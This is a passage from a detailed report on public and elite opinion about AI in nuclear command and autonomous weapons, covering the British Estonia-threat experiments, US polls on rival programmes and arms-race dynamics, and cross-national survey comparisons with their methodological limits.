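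UMass Amherst also reports that support for sole authority fell by 10 points during the crisis. The researchers divided the two weeks into three phases with about 250 respondents each, so the margin of error for a difference between two phases would be about 10 points. The fall may be real, but it is close to what chance could produce.

The same survey asked what respondents would do if ordered to take part in the nuclear bombing of a city full of civilians. Of those surveyed, 44% said they would comply and 42% said they would refuse. Many of the rest said they would ask for more information, protest or resign. People may act differently under real orders, but human crews might still resist an unlawful or mistaken one, and an automated launch system would remove that possibility.

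### Wording also changes support for nuclear strikes

Support for a nuclear strike depends heavily on what people think the alternative is. In a 2015 experiment by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, Americans imagined a ground war with Iran and chose between a land campaign expected to kill 20,000 more American soldiers and a nuclear strike expected to kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. A majority preferred the nuclear strike.

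Schwartz and Horowitz cite this research as a challenge to the nuclear taboo, a strong shared belief that countries must not use these weapons. They also cite a reply by Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020), who repeated the experiment with changed questions. Carpenter and Montgomery argued that Americans do care about sparing civilians, and that the apparent support for bombing them depends partly on how researchers ask.

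People answer very differently when asked about the law than when asked to choose between two sets of deaths. In a 2025 survey, UMass Amherst researchers found that 83% of Americans thought it should never be legal to launch a nuclear strike on an area populated by civilians. The figure covers both the general public and people with military training. A respondent could give that answer and still choose the strike in the Iran scenario, perhaps because saving American soldiers seemed more urgent than obeying the law.

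These experiments suggest that answers to a poll on automated launch would depend on whether it described the system as a way to guarantee retaliation, save time or remove human control. However, they did not vary whether a person or a machine ordered the strike.

### Why automation could make a threat more believable

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz have run the main experiments on automated nuclear launch. They studied whether such a system would help an enemy intimidate people. They did not ask whether people would accept one for their own country.

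A nuclear threat works only if its target believes it. If the target has nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, it can reasonably expect the leader making the threat to back down, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation.

Strategists compare this problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Both would rather lose than crash, so each hopes the other will swerve. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve or crash. The tactic fails if the other driver doesn't notice or has thrown out a steering wheel too.

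Leaders can make it harder for themselves to back down by threatening publicly, which puts their reputation at stake, by putting nuclear forces on high alert, or by letting lower-ranking officers launch. In each case, barring a mechanical failure, a person must still choose to use the weapons. A computer follows its program even when launching would be suicidal, unless its designers program it to take that into account. Leaders who hand it the decision therefore come closer to giving up their ability to back down.

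People would still have to build the system and switch it on, and they might be able to override it. The closest historical example, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, also left a decision to a human. Once activated, if it detected signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and could not reach the leadership, it transferred launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. It was meant to guarantee retaliation, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz studied a threat made to protect a conquest.

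### The threat over Estonia

In all three experiments, British participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In this scenario, the war in Ukraine had ended in 2025 and Vladimir Putin still led Russia. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain has a treaty commitment to help defend it.

Putin then threatened that Russia would "immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon" at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries. He would do so at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. The two versions of the threat differed in who controlled the launch:

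- **Human control.** "Putin would make the final decision whether or not to use nuclear weapons." British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that he had given the order to the Russian military.
- **Automation.** Putin announced that the response would be completely automated. If Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, its AI would launch a nuclear weapon. A computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. The intelligence agencies confirmed the order and added that the system was switched on.

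Schwartz and Horowitz measured whether participants believed the threat by asking for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO acted. To see whether the threat worked, they asked whether Britain should join NATO in using missiles or strike aircraft anyway. They also asked how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons by mistake, even if NATO did not act.

The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one. The MPs' exact percentages come from *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the paper, and the other figures come from the published version.

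| Outcome | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO acts | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference: 39.1% against 38.5% |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference: 28.2% against 26.3% |
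| Willingness to defy the threat | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |

### What the British public thought

In the September 2023 experiment, 20% of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of those who read the human-controlled one. With about 400 people in each group, the 9.1-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points. Automation clearly made some people more reluctant to defy the threat, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

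Much of the shift probably came from people who would not have supported military action anyway becoming more firmly opposed. Support for action was between 42% and 47% in the two groups, a difference of at most about 5 points. Even when told that a computer would launch in response, roughly two in five people wanted Britain to help defend Estonia. Some may have thought Russia was bluffing.

Whether Putin mentioned nuclear weapons also affected participants' answers. In the earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz explain that participants first read a vaguer warning that did not say Russia would use nuclear weapons. After this warning, 54% supported military action, compared with 45% after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. The share who thought nuclear use was more likely than not if NATO acted rose from 35% to 56%.

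Contrary to the researchers' expectations, automation did not significantly change how threatening participants found Russia or how much they supported higher military spending or nuclear disarmament. Participants already saw Russia as very threatening when Putin controlled the weapons, which left little room for automation to alarm them further.

The first experiment may have exaggerated the effect of automation. The human-controlled version said that Putin would make the final decision, which reminded readers that he could still change his mind, while the automated version explicitly ruled that out. When Schwartz and Horowitz removed both sentences about the final decision in February 2024, people still found the automated threat more believable and expected more accidents. But the effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

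There is good evidence that automation made this threat more believable to the British public, but weaker evidence that it made people back down. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, calls the changes meaningful but modest. It puts the effect on belief at over 13 points, slightly more than the 12.3 points the published paper gives for the first experiment.

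### The MPs were less willing to act but no more convinced

The MPs estimated almost the same chance of nuclear use whether Putin or a computer controlled the weapons. But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support military action when the threat was automated, a difference of about ten people in a sample of 117.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system, because it was unfamiliar and nobody can negotiate with a computer. An MP might put the chance of nuclear use at 40% in both cases but see a much wider range of possible outcomes with the machine, and so avoid the risk. Alternatively, MPs may have thought that backing down from an unprecedented automated threat would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

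Unlike participants in the public experiments, each MP read both threats, in random order. This design suits a small sample, but it also makes the contrast obvious, and some MPs may have felt they ought to respond to it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that such effects are usually small.

On average, the MPs leaned toward defending Estonia even after the automated threat. Their opposition to military action averaged 3.0 on a seven-point scale, somewhat higher than the 2.8 after the human-controlled threat.

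The MPs also did not expect significantly more accidents from the automated system. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith than the public in the testing a country would do before using it. If so, politicians could be more willing than voters to accept automation in their own country's nuclear forces, but this is a guess because the MPs were judging Russian technology.

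### Fear of an enemy's machine is not consent to one's own

None of these experiments measured support for automating Britain's own nuclear weapons. Backing down because a Russian computer might launch does not show approval of automated launch. The same fear could lead someone to want a ban on such systems, or to want Britain to build one.

The answers about accidents come closest to an opinion on the technology itself. Members of the public thought a mistaken nuclear launch was considerably more likely under automation, which Schwartz and Horowitz suggest could reduce support for adopting such systems. But in the American drone experiments by Zwald and colleagues, more autonomy had little effect on how reliable people thought the system was. People may trust machines less when a single error would be catastrophic, but the studies also differ in country, weapon and who owns the weapon.

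A direct test could give participants the same scenario but vary how Britain planned to respond if an attack killed its leaders. Some would read that it would retaliate automatically, and others that a surviving officer would decide. Participants would then say whether they approved. Researchers could also vary whether AI gave the order, advised the officer or only confirmed that an attack had happened, to measure approval of each task separately.

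The Estonia scenario also removed the difficulty of convincing others that an automated system is on, because participants learned this from intelligence agencies. A real government could bluff, hoping to gain the advantage without the danger, and would be unlikely to let rivals inspect its software. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim of automation could still have some effect if people believed it might be true, but they did not test how much doubt would weaken that effect.

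### What governments have promised

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, Britain, France and China have each made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. These are political commitments that a later government could change.

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. According to a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the United States was the first of the five officially recognised nuclear powers to adopt such a policy, and Britain and France adopted versions of it later that year.

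In November 2024, Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the same sentence about this in their accounts of the meeting. The ChinaTalk speaker considers this a success by the standards of American–Chinese arms control, but adds, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". The statement is also narrower than American policy because it covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the actions that inform it.

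A senior official told Politico in 2025 that the Trump administration also "supports the need to maintain human control over nuclear weapons", Futurism reports. But *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, September 2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists as saying that the Pentagon appeared to have no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command and control. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would add a legal limit if Congress passed it.

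These promises are all clearest about launch, the task that the public and experts are least likely to give a machine. They do not keep AI out of warning and advice. In the foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), retired general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write that policy has kept AI out of launch decisions, while AI is entering the sensing, warning and decision-support parts of nuclear command. A leader could then make the final decision but depend on machines for nearly all information about the attack.

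### Would public outcry block a change?

Voters might not stop a government from giving AI a larger role in nuclear command, even if they disliked the idea. Public discomfort has not ended the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch. The American lawmakers Ted Lieu and Edward Markey introduced a bill to limit the president's power to launch a nuclear first strike in 2016, and again in January 2019. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Markey said a new survey confirmed that Americans saw the need for a check on that power. A majority was still uncomfortable with sole authority in 2023.

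People can tell a pollster that they are "somewhat uncomfortable" with AI in nuclear command and never raise the matter with a politician. CSIS's *What does the American public think about US nuclear weapons policy?* explains that the public has paid less attention to nuclear issues since the Cold War, although new threats and the cost of modernising the weapons have made these issues more prominent. Only 30% of Americans say they are at least somewhat familiar with US nuclear weapons policy, according to an undated survey summary by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs.

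Most people can also miss disputes about military AI. On February 25, 2026, during a public conflict between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of War, 56% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it (ITIF, 2026). A software update to a warning system would probably attract far less attention. The New Republic pieced together its account of AI's growing role in American nuclear operations from government documents, contracting records and little-noticed statements by commanders, sources that few voters are likely to read.

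An openly automated launch system is more likely to provoke strong public opposition than AI that gives warnings or advice. It would contradict a promise that is easy to understand, and the public already expects such systems to cause accidents. A government that wanted to intimidate a rival with the system could not easily hide it from the public, because the rival would have to know that humans had given up control. In a democracy, strong opposition could make the plan too politically damaging for its supporters. Public opinion could also influence officials without any outcry. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog, 2025) examined this possibility with British parliamentarians and with American and British government employees.

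A system meant only to guarantee retaliation would need less publicity, at least while its owner was still building it. The public would also have little chance to object if a government switched it on during a crisis. Opposition in Britain or the United States could not stop Russia, the only one of these five powers that has not promised to keep humans in control.

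## Does a rival's AI programme raise support?

Americans are more willing to build autonomous weapons if they suppose that another country will build them first. In Gallup's survey of April and May 2025, 39% supported American development of these weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked about the same weapons but supposed that other nations were developing them first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32% (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*).

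### Two polls with similar results

From August 19 to 21, 2018, Brookings asked 2,000 American internet users, "Should AI technologies be developed for warfare?" It then asked the question again, adding "if we know adversaries already are developing them".

| Answer | Gallup 2025, no rival | Gallup 2025, others first | Brookings 2018, no rival | Brookings 2018, adversaries developing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
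| Strongly or definitely in favour | 12% | 25% | 18% | 29% |
| Somewhat or possibly in favour | 27% | 28% | 12% | 16% |
| Against | 48% | 32% | 39% | 25% |
| Unsure or no answer | 13% | 15% | 32% | 30% |

Strong support in the Gallup survey rose by 13 points, according to Axios, and total support rose by 14. Probably some lukewarm supporters became strong ones while former opponents became lukewarm supporters.

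Support in the Brookings poll reached only 45%, mainly because many respondents were undecided. Among those who gave an opinion, support rose from about 43% to 64%, similar to the rise from 45% to 62% in the Gallup survey. The similarity may be partly coincidental, because the Brookings question covers every military use of AI, including decision support, and does not specify which country would develop it.

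In both polls, opposition fell by about a third when the question included a rival's programme, while the share of undecided people hardly changed, so the net gain in support came from opponents. In Horowitz's 2015 experiment, describing the weapons as effective and protective seems to have won over mostly undecided people. A rival's programme may therefore persuade some people whom good performance would not.

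### A follow-up question is not an experiment

Gallup and Brookings apparently put both questions to the same people, so differences between two groups cannot explain the change. But respondents who hear the second question can see what the pollster has added, and may conclude that it ought to matter. Others may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. Nobody can tell from the results which of these opposing pressures was stronger. A survey experiment would avoid both by showing each respondent only one version of the question.

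The follow-up question also resembles an argument for American weapons. Axios points out that American defence officials describe competition with China in much the same way. The survey did not give respondents the obvious counterargument, that American weapons might lead the rival to build more.

Many respondents probably suspected that rivals were at work before Gallup mentioned it. In the same survey, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would attack the United States with AI within 20 years. Vigers and Lall also report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 85% believed a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way. For these people, the follow-up was mostly a reminder, though it also suggested that the United States would be behind.

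Surveys show no growth in American support as foreign programmes advanced, which suggests that a rival's programme raises support mainly when somebody draws attention to it. In Horowitz's 2015 baseline group, 38% favoured American development and 48% opposed it, and Gallup's figures ten years later were almost identical. Horowitz and colleagues found slightly more opposition to military AI in 2020 than in 2018. However, the samples and wording differ, and many Americans may never have heard of a particular foreign weapon.

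### News about allies raises support too

*AI on the Battlefield?* (2025), a study of 2,500 Americans, included an experiment, which the two polls did not. Telling participants that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased support for these weapons. This is better evidence than the polls that a foreign programme can change opinion. The abstract does not give the size of the effect, so it is unclear whether the polls exaggerate it.

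The study concludes that security concerns can "override opposition to these taboo weapons". The result for allies makes that explanation less certain, because an American who learns that Britain is building a weapon has little reason to fear a British attack. Such news could raise support in several other ways:

- It may make the weapons seem more acceptable, since friendly democracies are building them.
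- It may suggest that the weapons work.
- Some people may simply not want their country to fall behind, even behind a friend.

If news of a rival's AI programme raises support for AI command more than news of an ally's does, this would suggest that people are responding to a threat. Equal effects would suggest that they are following other countries' example, although fear could still play a part if people assume that allies are arming against a common enemy. Researchers could also ask participants how threatened they felt after reading the news.

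The study's other analysis compares people's existing attitudes. Support for using lethal AI weapons was highly correlated with perceived competition from other countries, general support for AI, and favourable views of militarism and American dominance. These correlations can't show whether perceived competition leads people to want the weapons, because someone who already wants a powerful military may pay more attention to rival countries.

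Other studies are consistent with a security explanation but don't prove it. Horowitz found more support for autonomous weapons when he presented them as necessary. Jungherr and colleagues found more support for military AI among people who saw greater risks in AI and among Europeans who distrusted Russia. However, in a four-country experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, the type of enemy made no significant difference to support. The experiment did not vary whether the enemy was building autonomous weapons.

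### Support for building is not support for deploying

The Gallup and Brookings questions about rivals concern only developing a working weapon, which is different from researching what it could do, deploying it with the armed forces, or using it in combat. Someone might want the United States to have a working autonomous weapon so that its forces can learn to defeat one, but not want them to use it in battle.

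Many Americans seem to hold roughly this view. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* of February 25, 2026, 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop AI-controlled weapons to understand them and defend against enemies, even if it chose not to deploy them. Only 21% chose developing and deploying them when that was one of several options, and 13% opposed even research.

The 50-point gap partly reflects the wording of the questions. The first question included two good reasons to agree and an assurance that agreeing would not commit the country to deployment. Morning Consult also did not ask a comparison group the same question without mentioning enemies, so the 71% does not show how much support that mention added. But the poll shows that a government could not treat support for a defensive research programme as permission to deploy its results.

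Among Republicans, 48% said the United States must develop these weapons to stay ahead of adversaries, while 34% wanted a ban because they are too dangerous and unethical.

Support does not always fall as the question moves from developing autonomous weapons to using them. In the 2020 survey by Horowitz and colleagues, Americans favoured using such weapons in an important mission more than developing them. A rival that had already deployed the weapons, or was attacking with them, might therefore directly raise support for their use. Researchers could test this by randomly telling respondents that the rival is researching, developing, deploying or using the weapons, then asking every group whether it would support its own country taking each of those four steps.

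### The arms-race argument

From these results it is tempting to conclude that public opinion could drive an arms race, with each public supporting new weapons because the other side is building them. The argument needs all of the following premises:

1. People in each country believe that the other is building autonomous weapons.
2. This belief makes them more willing to support building their own.
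3. Their support leads their government to build more than it otherwise would.
4. The other public notices, and its support rises in turn.
5. People do not demand an agreement strongly enough to stop the process.

American evidence for the second premise is fairly good, at least for development. The first premise is plausible for Americans, who widely expect foreign governments to use AI against them, but people can expect an attack without believing anything about a particular weapon. None of these surveys could show whether governments build more because voters approve.

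The fourth premise is weak even for the United States. An arms race has many rounds, and the polls cover only one. They compare support when no rival is mentioned with support when a rival is developing the weapons. If that rival then doubled its arsenal, support might rise again. It might also stay the same, because everyone a foreign programme can persuade has already changed their mind, or fall, because people fear war.

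A survey experiment from June 2018 suggests that further warnings about a rival may add little. In the experiment, reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* from the AI governance research group GovAI, all participants first read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. A control group read nothing more. The others read a short news article with one of three messages: that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or that it could lead to such a war and AI should instead serve all of humanity.

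The call to stay ahead of China did not detectably increase support for military investment. Only the plain warning of war changed opinion. According to GovAI, it led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The appeal to humanity warned of the same danger but had no such effect. Testing three messages on two policies gave six comparisons. If no message had any effect, at least one of six independent comparisons would still look significant at the 5% level about a quarter of the time. The warning's effect therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

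### People also want agreements

The last premise is harder to assess, because many people want both weapons and agreements. GovAI's participants weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, and the two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). In *AI on the Battlefield?*, news of foreign programmes increased support for the weapons, but competition from other countries did not influence support for global cooperation to limit AI in war.

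People can also support a treaty limiting AI weapons even if they are persuaded that rivals could gain by ignoring it. From July 30 to August 7, 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 Americans about a treaty that would let AI find a target but require a human to decide whether to fire (*Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The questionnaire included arguments on both sides. 60% found it convincing that countries outside the treaty, or cheating on it, would gain an advantage, but 74% favoured working toward the treaty, so at least 34% did both.

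The argument about rivals appeared in the same passage as claims that AI weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safe, so some of the 60% who found the passage convincing may have been responding to those claims. More people (81%) found the case for human control convincing. Support for the treaty had been higher in March 2024, at 81%, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

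A person can reasonably think that the United States should build autonomous weapons for as long as China does, and that both countries should stop. The Maryland treaty would have suited this person because it included United Nations inspections. In the 2025 Gallup survey, too, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, while 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. That question was about AI in general, though, so some of the rules people had in mind may have been unrelated to weapons.

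But these preferences may not restrain a government much, because it can start building weapons alone, while an agreement requires the rival's consent. If talks fail, people who wanted both weapons and an agreement may accept the weapons alone. Americans in GovAI's 2018 survey were not confident that the US and China would cooperate. On average, they put the chance at between 40% and 48% on each of five AI issues.

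Support for international rules also seems to be weakest in China and the United States, where an agreement would matter most. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, asking them to choose between pairs of regulatory proposals with randomly varied features. Overall, respondents preferred international to national rules, and the preference was clearer for AI in warfare than in policing or the workplace. In the results for each country, which combine all three fields, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. The American result is compatible with majority support for a treaty, since someone can support a treaty on one kind of weapon without generally preferring international rules. The Chinese result suggests that public demand for agreements may be weaker there,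 though people who prefer national rules do not necessarily want an arms race.

### The missing half of the evidence

Both polls and both experiments on foreign competition were American. To support the arms-race argument, researchers would need to show that people in China or Russia react to American weapons as Americans react to theirs. The reaction might be stronger there if people feel their country is behind, or weaker if they assume their government is already building whatever it needs.

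Gallup surveyed another 3,152 Americans in June 2026, but the summary in its *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) covers AI use, trust and training, and includes no new result on weapons.

Researchers can run matching experiments in rival countries. In 2024, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong) published experiments from China and the United States on the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive preparations look like a threat to another and lead it to arm too. A similar study of military AI could tell a random half of the American participants about a Chinese autonomous weapon and a random half of the Chinese participants about an equivalent American one. Participants in both countries would then say whether their country should build its own, and whether they would give it up if the other side did the same.

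## How much do attitudes differ between countries?

Almost all survey experiments on autonomous weapons have used American respondents, so their results would be misleading if Americans' views were unusual. Americans' answers to the oldest comparable question were fairly typical. In late 2018, 24% of Americans supported the use of autonomous weapons in war, compared with an average of 22% across 26 countries. National support ranged from 12% in Turkey and the Netherlands to 50% in India.

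### The Ipsos polls of 2017, 2018 and 2020

When Ipsos asked about fully autonomous weapons in January 2017, 56% of respondents in 23 countries said they were opposed and 24% said they were not. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* (2019) reports that 61% of 18,795 adults were opposed in the next round, held from November 26 to December 7, 2018. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that opposition again averaged 61% in the third round, held in 28 countries from November 20, 2020 to January 8, 2021.

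The table shows some of the national results. The 2020 figures come from Human Rights Watch (2021), an advocacy group that campaigns for a ban.

| Country | Support, 2018 | Oppose, 2018 | Oppose, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 50% | 37% | 36% |
| Israel | 41% | 41% | 53% |
| Brazil | 36% | 46% | 62% |
| China | 32% | 60% | 53% |
| United States | 24% | 52% | 55% |
| Great Britain | 21% | 54% | 56% |
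| Russia | 18% | 59% | 58% |
| France | 16% | 59% | 47% |
| Germany | 14% | 72% | 68% |
| Japan | 14% | 48% | 59% |
| Turkey | 12% | 78% | 73% |

Low support can reflect indecision as well as opposition. Japan and Germany had the same share of supporters in 2018, but 38% of Japanese respondents were undecided, compared with 14% of Germans.

Ipsos conducted the 2018 and 2020 polls for Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The question begins with the statement that the United Nations "is reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications" of the weapons, which suggests that something may be wrong with them, and it does not mention rivals or any military advantage. This wording probably raised opposition overall, but it matters less for comparing countries because respondents everywhere read the same introduction.

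The samples are a bigger problem for comparisons. Ipsos recruits from an online panel, and in 2018 it considered the samples representative in only 16 of the 26 countries. In the other ten, respondents were richer and better connected than the population. The six countries with the most support (India, Israel, Brazil, China, Mexico and Peru) are all among these ten, so some of their support may come from polling the urban middle class. But Turkey, which had the highest opposition of any country, is also among them. India's 50% is best read as an estimate for Indians who are online and fairly well off.

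The 2018 poll also excluded everyone over 64. Opposition rose with age, so the poll probably understated it slightly in most countries.

Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong* reports that opposition rose by 16 percentage points in Brazil, 12 in Israel and 11 in Japan between the 2018 and 2020 polls. After allowing for weighting, Ipsos puts the uncertainty of the 2018 results at 5 points either way for a sample of 1,000 and 6.5 for a sample of 500. A change between two polls therefore has to exceed about 7 points in the larger samples, or 9 in the smaller ones, to stand out from chance. All three increases are large enough, but the American rise from 52% to 55% is not.

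Opposition in Europe was higher when the question was about policy. In October 2019, YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their government should work towards an international ban. The countries included Finland and Ireland, which Ipsos had not polled. According to Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019), 73% said yes and only 13% said no, so there was little sign that the European public wanted its governments to keep the option open.

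### Error rates matter in four countries

Countries can have different levels of support and still react to new information in the same way. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested this in *Mind over Metal* with a preregistered survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

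Information about risk had a similar influence in all four countries. In the 2022 American drone experiment, most people switched to the autonomous drone once it was safer, and the similarity across countries makes it less likely that this large shift was peculiar to Americans. The similarity is a little surprising, because opponents in different countries give different reasons. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, 65% of Australian opponents were concerned about technical failures, compared with 54% of Brazilian and 17% of Turkish opponents. A study that included Turkey might find that error rates matter less there.

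The type of enemy had no significant effect. Rosendorf and colleagues had suspected that earlier experiments exaggerated support by using terrorists as targets, as their own drone experiment did with Boko Haram. This result suggests the choice of target did not matter much, at least for the two kinds of enemy they compared.

Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than those in the other three countries. The summary from the researchers' institute includes no sample sizes, effect sizes or fieldwork dates, so it is unclear how much more supportive they were. It is also unclear how similar reactions to risk were across the four countries, since a small experiment can easily miss a moderate difference.

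### Most disagreement is within countries

The nine-country survey, conducted from January 28 to March 2, 2026, allows a more exact comparison. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 7, excluding people who gave no answer.

| Country | All six military uses of AI | Autonomous lethal use | Perceived benefits of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.39 | 4.98 | 5.24 |
| Taiwan | 5.30 | 5.06 | 5.00 |
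| Spain | 5.15 | 4.87 | 4.69 |
| Italy | 5.00 | 4.65 | 4.45 |
| France | 4.97 | 4.42 | 4.25 |
| United States | 4.88 | 4.31 | 4.55 |
| Germany | 4.83 | 4.15 | 4.25 |
| Finland | 4.79 | 4.22 | 4.11 |
| United Kingdom | 4.61 | 3.89 | 4.37 |

About 5% of the variation in support for the six uses is between countries, and the rest is between people within the same country. Jungherr and colleagues estimate the variance of national averages around the overall average at 0.079, and the variance of individuals around their own country's average at 1.57. The share between countries is therefore 0.079 / (0.079 + 1.57). A typical country's average is about 0.3 points from the overall average, while a typical person is about 1.25 points from their own country's average.

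A share of 5% can still include noticeable gaps between countries. The average rating of the autonomous lethal system was 1.17 points higher in Taiwan than in Britain, nearly three times the average drop in rating from AI that suggests attacks to AI that carries them out. But opinions vary so much within each country that the two sets of ratings overlap heavily. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Taiwanese respondent would rate the system higher than a randomly chosen Briton about 70% of the time.

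National averages may differ because countries contain different mixtures of people. If Taiwan has more AI optimists than Finland, and optimists everywhere favour military AI, Taiwan will have a higher average even if optimists in both countries think alike. Jungherr and colleagues tested this by adding individual attitudes, age, gender and education to their model. The variance between countries fell from 0.079 to 0.041 (48%).

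Taiwan and Finland both fear a powerful neighbour, but support for the six uses is 0.51 points higher in Taiwan. The Taiwanese also score 0.89 points higher on the perceived benefits of AI. Each point on that scale goes with 0.45 points more support, so the difference in optimism alone would produce a gap of 0.40 points. Finns are more hawkish, which should narrow the gap by about 0.09. Together, these attitudes account for perhaps three-fifths of the difference between the two countries.

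The 48% is a share of the 5%, not of all disagreement about military AI. Both figures are rough because they are based on only nine countries, and adding a tenth with unusual views could change them considerably.

### Distrust of Russia has a small link with support

In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who trusted Russia less were more supportive of military AI, but the difference was small. Each one-point drop in trust was associated with 0.04 points more support in Germany and 0.05 points more in the other three countries. Someone with no trust in Russia would therefore be 0.24 to 0.30 points more supportive than an otherwise similar person who trusted it completely.

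Jungherr and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and it estimates 27 links, one for each of three major powers in each of nine countries. The Finnish estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. That may be because Finns hardly differ in their trust in Russia, which averaged 1.79 out of 7, the lowest of the nine countries. But Britons and the French also distrusted Russia strongly, and the researchers found no clear link in either country.

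Trust in China also did not predict support anywhere, including Taiwan. Taiwanese respondents who distrusted China were about as supportive as those who did not, which is evidence against fear of invasion being the main reason for Taiwan's high average. But the threat may have raised support among nearly everyone there, whatever they think of Beijing's conduct, and comparing Taiwanese respondents with one another would not detect that.

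### When can national averages be ranked?

Ranking countries by their survey answers assumes that a 5 means the same thing in each of them. It may not if, for example, people in one country habitually give higher numbers. The survey scale is then like a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. It correctly measures how much a room warms up, but comparing its reading with that of an accurate thermometer in another room can give the wrong answer about which room is warmer.

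Researchers use a series of increasingly strict statistical tests to check whether survey answers are comparable across countries. An early test checks whether the same difference in attitude changes the answers to each question by the same amount in every country. A stricter one checks whether people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers wherever they live. The survey passed the earlier test, so it is reasonable to compare how strongly optimism about AI predicts support in different countries.

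The stricter test gave a mixed result. By the usual rule, a survey fails if a measure of the model's fit worsens by more than 0.010. Fit worsened by 0.015 when Jungherr and colleagues treated all six uses as one attitude, and by 0.009, just within the limit, when they separated lethal from non-lethal uses. The country ranking based on all six uses is therefore the least reliable, and even the 5% of variation between countries may partly reflect differences in how people answer survey questions. The researchers call the national averages approximate.

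Translation is one possible cause of the differences between countries. Ipsos translated the questionnaire from German into English and from English into the other languages, and had independent linguists review the translations. Small differences in wording remained. The English version describes AI that suggests "attack options", but the Italian version describes AI that suggests targets to attack, so Italians were judging a slightly different system.

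Differences between countries can also reflect how people answer surveys. On average, Taiwanese respondents agreed that Taiwan should do everything in its power, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states (5.31 out of 7), but they also agreed that military force is never justified (5.48). Perhaps they understood the second statement as a condemnation of aggression. But if some of them tend to choose high numbers regardless of the question, Taiwan's ratings of military AI may also be too high.

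Missing answers could also change the order of the countries. In France, 326 of the 1,000 respondents did not rate the autonomous lethal system, compared with 97 in China. If those 326 had given it an average rating of 3, the French average would have been 3.96, just below neutral, instead of 4.42.

### Why do Chinese respondents look opposed in one poll and supportive in another?

In 2018, 60% of Chinese respondents opposed autonomous weapons. In 2026, the Chinese average for the autonomous lethal system was 4.98, well above neutral.

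China's results are less puzzling when compared with those of other countries instead of with the midpoint of a scale. Seven countries were in both the 2018 poll and the 2026 survey: China, the United States, Britain, Italy, Spain, France and Germany. China had the most support both times, and *Mind over Metal* also found the highest support there. China's opposition in 2018 looks high partly because only 8% of Chinese respondents were undecided, compared with about a quarter of American, British and French respondents. The order of the other six countries changed much more, with Britain falling from third in 2018 to last in 2026.

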